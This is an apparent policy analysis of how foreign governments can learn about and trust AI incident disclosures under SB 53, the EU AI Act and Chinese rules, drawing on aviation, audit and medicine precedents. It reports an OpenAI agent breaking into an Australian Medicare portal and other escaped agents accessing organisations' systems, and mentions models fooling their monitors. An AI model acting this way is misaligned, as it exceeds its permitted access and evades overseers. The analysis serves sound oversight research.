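California's Public Records Act lets almost anyone ask state agencies for documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use. Legislators found that publishing these could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A foreign ministry that asked the Office of Emergency Services for OpenAI's filings could therefore expect a refusal.

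The Office and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, a list that doesn't include foreign governments. An ally could ask the federal government for a report it received from California, since SB 53 sets no rules for what federal officials do with it. Summaries of the risks from internal use are harder to get, because the power to pass on reports doesn't mention them and the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

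California itself could receive fewer reports. The Office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require companies to report to the state. Companies could then report incidents only to the federal government. The Office's annual summary, due from January 2027, covers only incidents the Office has reviewed, so it could shrink even if the number of incidents grew.

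The summary won't name companies, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From the same date, the attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports. If the first summary listed three incidents and the second listed 20 warnings from employees, foreign readers could reasonably suspect that companies were reporting too little.

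Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential and to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. But it also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain or Japan could try to negotiate such an arrangement, though the Commission would still decide what to share, and companies might be less frank with it if they expected it to share their reports with other governments. SB 53 has no comparable provision for sharing information abroad.

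China's filing rules don't provide for sharing filings with foreign governments. They require officials to keep companies' commercial secrets confidential, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer could still choose to brief a foreign government, but a foreign investigator who asked for its test logs might get only what Chinese authorities had approved.

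### What nobody collects

Outsiders can learn little about military work from any of the three systems. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the Chinese registry leaves out military research. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model in Europe must still report on that model, even if it is also used to build one of these exempt systems.

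Regulators also learn little about models that companies use in-house. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about these models. Their own questions include whether internal agents typically work without human steering for seconds, hours or days, what share of the changes to the software that trains new models a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if its models can fool the systems that monitor them. A developer could send California a summary on time every three months without answering any of these questions.

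A small neutral state may care mostly about the models its citizens use, which public reports cover. An ally can ask about what the reports leave out, and may itself work with the American military. For a rival, the omitted subjects are probably the most important ones. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help it learn about them, because companies have no duty to report on them.

The gaps could also make an accident look like an attack. Suppose an American AI agent turns up in the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing would want to know whether a company had lost control of it or the US military had sent it. Even a complete record of company incidents would cover only the first possibility. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that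 "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### The Medicare break-in

Information can travel slowly between friendly countries too. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The article draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

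OpenAI found the break-in when it searched billions of past test and training runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. In early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company didn't formally tell the government about the break-in until a week after that meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted press report.

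OpenAI emailed the notice on 10 September to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. It said its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or login credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

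Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | 88 | Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency |
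| 17 September | 90 | Senior advisers to the minister responsible for Services Australia |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |

Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. Its staff searched their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI disclosed. But a government can make this check only if it knows there is something to look for. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

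Kwon told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching for more incidents. The number of organisations isn't directly comparable with the 80 losses of control OpenAI reported to California, because a single escape can affect several organisations.

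### Did OpenAI have to tell Australia?

OpenAI's agent probably didn't break Australian law when it got into the government portal. The report on HeadTopics says it broke no current law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Australia's ABC, says officials privately called a breach of Australian law unlikely while a government task force was still looking into the question. The federal police told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that no crime occurred. *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded to parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents.

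California's SB 53 wouldn't have helped Australia. The break-in apparently injured nobody, so it probably wasn't reportable under that law. Even if it had been, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's government, not Australia's. SB 53 also doesn't require companies to warn the victims of an incident. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office, and the AI Act doesn't require that office to alert Australia.

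Australia now plans its own reporting duty. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this sets neither a rule nor a start date. The government also wants a new regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which might make them more willing to report incidents they don't yet fully understand.

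A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would remove only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, when it discovered the break-in, the Australian government would have heard 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the 54 days between the break-in and its discovery, the law would have to make companies search their logs. It should also name the office that receives reports, so that companies don't send them to a public inbox.

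Such deadlines are easy to miss, even for the Australian government. A federal audit found that Services Australia took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took about 29 days from documenting the incident to sending its email, apparently without any legal duty to send it. The comparison is rough because the Services Australia breaches involved personal information and needed their own assessments.

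### Secret filings and public ones

Companies probably tell a regulator more if they expect it to keep their answers secret. Suppose a developer would publish 20 of its incidents but would describe 60 in a confidential filing. A foreign government learns about more incidents from the confidential system only if the home regulator passes on more than a third of what it receives. An ally that gets half of the filed cases would learn about 30 incidents, while a rival that gets none would lose access to the 20 that the developer would otherwise have published.

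Even an allied government that receives half of the disclosures has to trust the regulator that they are a typical half and not the mildest half. Publication makes it riskier for a company to give a selective account, because victims and competitors can read it and object. It also lets governments with no diplomatic ties to the company's home state read the same account as everyone else. However, publication also gives the company more reason to leave things out.

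Governments that receive such information may also prefer secrecy. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". The portal had already been offline for three days, which weakened the usual case for keeping a flaw quiet until it is fixed. The government also withheld the findings of its rapid review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. If New Zealand's health portals had a similar weakness, its government would have had to wait for Canberra or OpenAI to disclose what they knew.

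Charnock and colleagues recommend a compromise for internal models: the public gets summaries, regulators and trusted third parties get sensitive details, and some facts are published after a short delay. The same could work for incidents. Once the victim had fixed the flaw, the company could publish the date, the kind of system its agent had entered and whether the agent had taken anything, and keep the full logs confidential. Foreign governments would then at least know which questions to ask.

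### Channels between governments

An agreement between two regulators could provide the most detail, because it could cover the companies' original filings. The Commission could use Article 78 to agree with Australia that each would pass on any report involving the other's public bodies. An agreement with the United States would be harder to design. California holds the SB 53 filings, but its list of permitted recipients includes the federal government and no foreign ones, so the federal government would probably have to obtain the filings first and then decide what to share.

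The government institutes that test AI models are another possible channel. They formed an international network in November 2024, with founding members including Australia, the EU, Kenya, Britain and the United States, but not China. Their joint work has mostly been about how to test models, but some members have unusual access to companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American institutes examine non-public versions of their safeguards, and the testers found several ways around them. Such experts could probably learn more from an incident report than a foreign ministry could.

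But the network doesn't give its members a right to companies' incident reports, and the Medicare case suggests they may not hear quickly even from their own governments. When an aide to the minister asked on 19 September whether anyone had brought in Australia's AI Safety Institute, Services Australia's security chief answered "No" and offered to contact it the following week. Foreign institutes couldn't have warned their Australian colleagues in August unless OpenAI had told them first.

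An Australian parliamentary committee recommended getting information more directly, by placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and by requiring companies that train new models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The access requirement would work only if companies want to train models there.

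The main prospective route for sharing this information between the United States and China is the "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up. The White House announced it on 25 September (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

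How much information reaches foreign governments will depend heavily on the threshold for an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

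Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Neither has fully done this, because the White House hasn't named a penalty for companies that don't report and China's four-hour reporting rule may not cover the developer of an escaped agent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They scheduled further AI talks for 27 November, United Daily News reported. Military AI will be harder to cover. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement after their talks included this.

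Even with a working hotline, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington. Suppose Beijing thinks the agent in the port is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Washington calls to say that a company lost control of it. If Washington would say this after 90% of accidents, and also after 50% of attacks to disguise them, the call would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to only about 64%. If Washington also sent the developer's logs, and could supply convincing ones after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the estimate would rise to 90%. To send the logs in time, Washington would need the power to get them from the developer within hours, and Beijing would need the same power over Chinese companies.

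## When have governments relied on another country's regulator?

Governments rely every day on what foreign officials tell them about other industries, although the Chinese government would have reason to doubt a US account of a stray AI agent. Someone who takes an American medicine in Lyon or boards a Boeing in Jakarta depends partly on inspectors in another country. The four cases below differ in how far people abroad were willing to rely on such checks and in what they asked for before doing so.

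| Case | What companies disclosed | Who vouched for it | What the foreign side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| International accounting rules | Annual accounts in a common format | Auditors and national enforcement bodies | Investors traded more cheaply, mainly where enforcement had improved |
| Audits of Chinese companies | Accounts for American investors | Audit firms in China and Hong Kong | The US threatened a trading ban until its own inspectors could see the files |
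| Boeing 737 MAX | Design documents and safety analyses | The US aviation regulator | Other authorities accepted its approval, then grounded the aircraft and ran their own reviews |
| Medicines | Factory and production records | Inspectorates in the EU and the US | Each side assessed the other's inspectorate, then accepted its reports |

### The same accounting rules, enforced differently

From 2005, the EU required most listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a set of accounting rules that many other countries also adopted. The change is a useful test of what a disclosure mandate can do by itself, because countries enforced similar rules very differently.

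Researchers use the cost of trading a company's shares as an indirect measure of how much investors trust its accounts. A dealer might buy a share at $99.50 and sell it at $100.50, a gap called the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen the spread when customers may know something about the company that its accounts don't reveal. More reliable accounts should therefore narrow the spread and make the shares more liquid (easier to trade).

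In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2008) studied over 3,100 companies in 26 countries after the companies had to switch to IFRS. They compared these companies' yearly results from 2001 to 2005 with those of companies that hadn't switched. Liquidity improved by about 3% to 6% on three of the four measures, but only in the half of the countries with stronger legal enforcement. They found a similar split between countries where companies already reported their earnings fairly openly and countries where they didn't.

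Shares in companies that had voluntarily adopted the rules years earlier also became more liquid when the mandate arrived. These companies' accounting rules hadn't changed, so the increase probably had another cause. Daske and colleagues suspected that some governments had tightened enforcement at the same time, although they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as easier comparison with companies that had just switched.

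Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) looked into that suspicion in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. They asked securities regulators, accountants and academics when each country had substantially changed its enforcement. They combined the answers with 613,752 quarterly observations of companies between 2001 and 2009, from up to 35 countries that adopted the rules and 21 that didn't.

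Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom strengthened enforcement just as they introduced the rules. Some created new agencies or raised penalties, and all five began to review companies' accounts proactively. Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in these countries, which saved investors an average of $350,000 to $1.5 million a year in trading costs for each company. Christensen and colleagues found little evidence of improvement in the other adopting countries, even those with good regulators. Japan strengthened enforcement without adopting the rules, and its companies' shares also became more liquid.

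Governments didn't choose at random whether to tighten enforcement, and the five may have made other improvements to financial reporting at the same time. In *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, Barth and Israeli (2013) interpreted the results differently, arguing that the new rules and the stricter enforcement both helped, and that the gains were largest when countries combined them.

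On one reading, a new AI disclosure law could be useful to foreign readers even if the state barely enforced it. Christensen and colleagues' reading suggests that such a law would be of very little use. Either way, if another country copied California's SB 53 word for word, a foreign government should look at what that country's officials did to check companies' statements before giving those statements much more weight.

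These studies measure the behaviour of investors, many of them domestic, not governments. But investors lose money when they trust inaccurate accounts, so they have good reason to notice whether anyone enforces the rules.

### American inspectors in Shanghai

The dispute over Chinese audits more closely resembles the relationship between AI rivals. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator set up in 2002, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. Most countries reached agreements with American regulators on inspections. China didn't, and in 2009 it restricted access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese companies could therefore raise money in New York using accounts whose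 auditors American officials couldn't properly check.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which companies would be banned from trading on American markets if a foreign government blocked the PCAOB from fully inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking inspections, so two more such findings would trigger the ban.

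China signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions that would give its inspectors full access:

- they choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities;
- they see complete audit files and can keep what they need;
- they can interview everybody who worked on the audits.

Who chooses the audits to inspect can greatly affect whether inspectors find poor work. Suppose an audit firm did poor work for 20% of its clients. Inspectors who picked eight audits at random would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one bad audit. If Chinese officials picked the eight, they could leave out every bad audit and reduce that chance to zero.

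The PCAOB called the agreement "only a first step" and tested it before changing its 2021 finding. According to National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms*, the PCAOB sent 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms' audits of eight companies, which were state-owned or in sensitive industries. In December 2022 it announced that it had obtained complete access, and it withdrew the finding.

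The PCAOB's decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits, and inspectors had already identified numerous deficiencies, according to Vedder's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*, a law firm's summary. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* page records that it published its first inspection reports on these firms in May 2023, and that in November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. A government could likewise gain full access to an AI developer's records and find that the developer's tests were poor.

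The PCAOB said it gained access to Chinese firms' audit papers only because of the leverage the 2020 law gave it, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. That seems right, since China had resisted for more than a decade and hundreds of its companies stood to lose their American listings.

The agreement still holds, but US officials continue to question it. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine how robust the access was. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China may be "gaming" the deal. In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that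 this was the first visit to mainland China by a head of the board under the agreement, and that cooperation still depends on full access.

The United States has relied on China's regulators only to let its inspectors in, never to vouch for these audits, and it kept the power to reverse its finding if they stopped allowing access. Rival governments probably can't expect much more than this from each other on AI, and even this required leverage that few governments have over a foreign developer.

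### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities trusted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) much more. The country where a company designs an aircraft normally certifies it first, and other authorities then approve it after a lighter check. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it later that month, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

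The FAA had itself relied heavily on Boeing. American law lets it delegate some certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and Boeing staff did much of that work on the MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

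China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA told other authorities that same day that it still considered the aircraft airworthy, but Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU grounded it the next day. The FAA did the same a day later. Foreign regulators' decades of deference to the FAA ended within about three days, before investigators had established the full cause of either crash.

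The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China and Indonesia, to help review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a settlement with American prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Although deceiving the FAA was already a crime, foreign authorities had accepted an approval based partly on misleading information.

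EASA insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed other critical systems besides MCAS, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA let the MAX fly again that November, and EASA did so in January 2021, after adding its own conditions. China accepted the changes in December 2021, but its airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Relations between the US and China were poor by then, so safety may not fully explain the delay.

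Foreign authorities still relied on the FAA to some extent. EASA accepted most of the FAA's solution for the MAX and continued to use its work on other aircraft, but planned to look more closely at new Boeing models. EASA could choose how far to rely on the FAA because it had its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing needed its approval to sell in Europe. A small country without such experts could do little more than choose which large regulator to follow.

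AI regulators currently depend on companies at least as much as the FAA depended on Boeing. In California, for example, the developer is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. A regulator's mistakes may also be harder to see in AI. Everyone knew that two new aircraft had crashed within five months, but when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, none of the three noticed.

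### Inspecting the inspectors of medicine factories

For years, European and American officials inspected many of the same medicine factories. American inspectors would fly to Italy to check a plant that Italian inspectors had recently visited, and European inspectors made similar trips to the United States. The two sides agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but the part of the agreement on medicines never took full effect.

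The United States and the European Union tried again from 2014, and this time each side studied how the other's inspectors worked. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed audits of European inspectorates and assessed whether they could carry out inspections that met American requirements. European officials assessed the FDA in turn. The two sides signed a revised agreement in 2017.

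When the revised agreement took effect in November 2017, the FDA recognised the inspectorates of eight of the EU's 28 member states. It added the others as it finished assessing them, the last being Slovakia's in July 2019. All 28 countries applied the same EU rules on how to make medicines, but the FDA still wanted evidence about each inspectorate. Its caution is consistent with the accounting studies, in which similar rules had different results depending on who enforced them.

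Assessing an inspectorate can be worth the trouble because it helps a foreign official judge every certificate the inspectorate issues. Suppose the official believes that 80% of factories in a country are safe, and that local inspectors pass 98% of the safe ones. If the inspectors also pass 10% of the unsafe ones, a certificate raises the official's confidence that a factory is safe from 80% to about 98%. If they pass 70% of the unsafe ones, confidence rises only to about 85%. The official can't tell these two inspectorates apart from their certificates, but might be able to by watching them work.

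In August 2017 European authorities signed a confidentiality commitment that allowed the FDA to send them full inspection reports, including trade secrets. The EU could use this as a model for sharing AI companies' filings under Article 78 of the AI Act.

Each side kept the right to inspect a factory in the other's territory if it saw a need. The agreement at first excluded vaccines and medicines made from human plasma. Even close trading partners that had spent years checking each other therefore limited their reliance on one another.

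### How well these cases fit AI

In all four industries, inspectors could compare what they found with fairly settled standards. Medicine inspectors in Italy and the United States, for example, broadly agree on how a factory should clean its equipment and record its temperatures. By contrast, AI developers under the EU code write their own criteria for acceptable risk. An outside assessor could therefore judge whether a regulator catches and punishes lies, but would find it much harder to judge whether the regulator accepts too much risk.

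Inspectors also return to the same factories and audit firms, so foreign governments can assess a regulator over many years. AI regulators in California and Brussels have been enforcing their rules for less than a year. Experience in the older industries also suggests that trust takes a long time to build. The medicines agreement took 21 years to get from the first signature to full recognition, and American inspectors got full access to Chinese audit files 13 years after China restricted it. By comparison, a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in one year.

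The parties in these cases usually had commercial reasons to cooperate. The EU and the United States could save inspectors' time, and airlines everywhere wanted to fly. The audit dispute is the main exception, because China had treated the files as a matter of national security. It eventually let Americans examine the audits of state-owned companies, so such objections aren't always final. But the logs of an AI hacking test might show a reader how to break into a power grid, which an audit file is unlikely to do. China and the United States would both be much more reluctant to share such logs.

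Political disputes can also decide whether a government relies on a foreign regulator. In 2019 the EU stopped recognising Swiss stock exchange rules as equivalent to its own because talks on a broader treaty with Switzerland had stalled, not because it had found fault with Swiss supervision. A government could likewise refuse to rely on a foreign AI regulator for political reasons, even if that regulator had a good record.

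Friendly governments could start by observing each other's reviews before making a formal agreement. Britain could ask to watch the EU's AI Office check a company's model report, as FDA staff watched European audits, and let the AI Office watch its own testing in return. Britain would learn whether the officials ask hard questions and notice missing evidence, which it can't learn from the published summary. California would find this harder to offer because SB 53 limits the sharing of incident reports.

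## Which features of a state make its disclosure law believable abroad?

Foreign officials can judge a regulator's competence by watching it work. It is harder to tell whether it would punish one of its own country's most valuable companies for deceiving a rival government, because the home government might welcome the deception.

### When the home state gains from the lie

Suppose an American developer tells Chinese officials that its best model can't break into power grids, although its own tests show that it can. American officials who discovered this might decide not to punish the company, because a fine would reveal the truth to Beijing and weaken a company that the United States depends on for its lead in AI. Chinese officials would have the same reasons to protect a Chinese developer that misled Washington.

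American leaders are open about wanting to stay ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and President Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). They disagreed about slowing down, but a reader in Beijing would notice that both want China to stay behind.

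A law can lose much of its force through weaker enforcement, even if its text stays the same. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act makes it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. In February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations, arguing that enforcement made American companies less competitive. The Justice Department resumed them that June with narrower priorities. A foreign government that had read only the statute would have missed the fall in q, the chance that the home state punishes an offence it has detected.

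The effect on AI disclosures could be large. Suppose the home state punishes 60% of the lies it detects when they deceive its own citizens, but only 10% when they deceive only a rival. If it detects half of all lies and the fine is $600 million, a company's expected fine is $180 million for a lie that deceives citizens and $30 million for one that deceives only the rival. In the earlier group of 200 companies, gains from lying are spread evenly up to $400 million, and a reader starts with a 50% belief that a company is safe. A claim of containment would raise that belief to about 63% at the domestic rate of punishment but only to about 51% at the rate for lies to the rival, so a rival that judged the state by its domestic cases would trust the claim too much.

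A rival government has some protection against being deceived when it reads the same document as everyone else. A company that lies in its published safety framework also deceives customers and investors at home, which gives its own government reason to punish it. Officials in Beijing should therefore give more weight to a public framework than to a letter written for their embassy. Publication offers less protection if the company has privately told its own government the truth.

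How believable a disclosure is also depends on its subject. A home state gains little if a rival wrongly believes that escaped agents are under control, because the rival could mistake an accident for an attack. But it may gain a great deal if the rival misjudges what the home state's models can do.

### What to look for from abroad

Foreign officials can look at who decides whether to punish a company, even though they can't observe the state's motives. If prosecutors bring cases over 80% of detected lies and courts uphold 75% of those cases, the state punishes 60% of detected lies. But suppose the president's office can stop prosecutions, and stops five out of six that would help a rival state. The state then punishes only 10% of the detected lies that deceived that rival. The regulator therefore needs to be independent of officials who run foreign policy or promote the industry.

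Courts must be able to rule against both leading companies and the state. If officials can punish a company for an honest report that embarrasses them, the company is safest saying something reassuring, and penalties would then make its documents less reliable.

Protected whistleblowers and a free press help expose lies in a company's disclosures and let foreigners see when the state ignores them. A government can still shield the company after a newspaper publishes an engineer's account of the lie, but it has to do so in public.

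An independent regulator also needs people who can read test logs, or it will depend on the company to explain them. Countries seem to find it easier to write rules than to staff the regulators that apply them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh judged from public information that 16 of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating AI standards, but that only seven had fairly stable arrangements for the organisation, resources and willingness needed to govern.

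The best evidence that these protections work is a record of punishing national champions. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 30% chance that a state treats its champions impartially, and that an impartial state would punish 80% of their exposed lies while a protective one would punish 20%. One punishment raises the official's estimate to about 63%, and a second raises it to about 87%. If the first exposed lie goes unpunished, the estimate falls to about 10%. The cases need to be relevant, though, because a state can punish a company much more easily for cheating consumers at home than for fooling a rival state.

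### Are democracies more believable?

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether democracies make more credible threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", or punishment by people at home, which grow as the public confrontation continues. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, which would make their intentions easier to read. Kenneth Schultz pointed instead to opposition parties, which hope to win office and so have an incentive to speak up when the government is bluffing. A threat that the opposition supports is therefore easier to believe.

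Autocrats can also face audience costs if people at home are able to punish them and disapprove of empty threats, and if foreigners can see this. Soviet officials, for example, removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their own posts. In disputes between 1946 and 1999, a threatened state had an estimated 27% chance of responding with military action if the threat came from either an established democracy or a one-party state. The chance was 48% for threats from dictators who personally controlled appointments and the security services, and 44% for threats from new democracies, whose institutions outsiders had not yet seen tested.

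Democracies also differ from one another. The political scientists Potter and Baum examined 35 years of military disputes and found that voters need both effective, widespread media and a strong opposition to learn about foreign policy blunders. If either is missing, a leader can drop a threat with little fear of voters.

*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) found "surprisingly weak" statistical evidence that democracies make more credible threats, because the most commonly used data sets contained few successful democratic threats. The estimates for one-party states rest on the same kind of data, so this criticism probably applies to them too. Histories of crises since 1945 contain hardly any clear cases of audience costs at work. Leaders tend to avoid unambiguous threats, and voters care more about the policy than about whether leaders are consistent. Authoritarian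 governments also don't seem to think about democratic audiences in the way the theory assumes, so American elections may not make the United States more credible to Beijing.

### From threats to company filings

Some of this reasoning applies to companies. A foreign government has more reason to believe a developer if someone in its home country can punish it for lying, and if foreigners would see whether that happened. Knowing that the home country is a democracy is not enough to establish either condition.

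Voters may have less reason to punish a false disclosure than a leader's failed bluff. A failed bluff damages the country's reputation, but voters may not mind if a company fools a rival government about its models. Leaders also back down in public, whereas a false sentence about a test environment can go unnoticed for years.

Safety statements are also more like assurances, or promises to hold back, than like threats. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that coercion requires the target to believe both that it will suffer if it refuses a demand and that it will be spared if it complies. A developer that promises to stop training at a dangerous threshold is giving an assurance. Even if a government always carries out its threats, that doesn't show that its companies will keep such promises.

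### Three regulators compared

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to act | California's elected attorney general, under SB 53 | The Commission, which also negotiates trade deals | The CAC, which is also a Party office |
| Courts | Can rule against governments and companies | Can cancel the Commission's fines | Work under Party leadership |
| Press and whistleblowers | Free press, and SB 53 protects some safety staff | Mostly free press, and the AI Office has a whistleblower channel | The state censors the press |
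| Technical staff | Federal experts test models, but California enforces SB 53 | A small unit in the AI Office | Officials test chatbots, mainly for banned content |
| Action against national champions | California has sued OpenAI, but no court has ruled | Large fines for carmakers, none yet for an AI developer | Large fines for Alibaba and Didi |

### California and Washington

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answers to the state's voters, not to the president, and he doesn't conduct foreign policy. He therefore gains little if a lie to China succeeds. This makes the state's disclosure law more believable abroad, though Beijing could easily overlook this advantage.

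But California has a financial interest in its AI companies. The industry's venture capital helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus, according to budget projections reported by the Los Angeles Times. The state therefore has a lot to lose, which makes Bonta's suit against OpenAI a more convincing signal, though suing a company that alarms voters can also be popular. A later attorney general facing a deficit might be more lenient.

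The federal government has been trying to restrain state AI laws for a year. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging these laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted, or overridden, where they conflict with federal rules. California is especially exposed because it has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and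 tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

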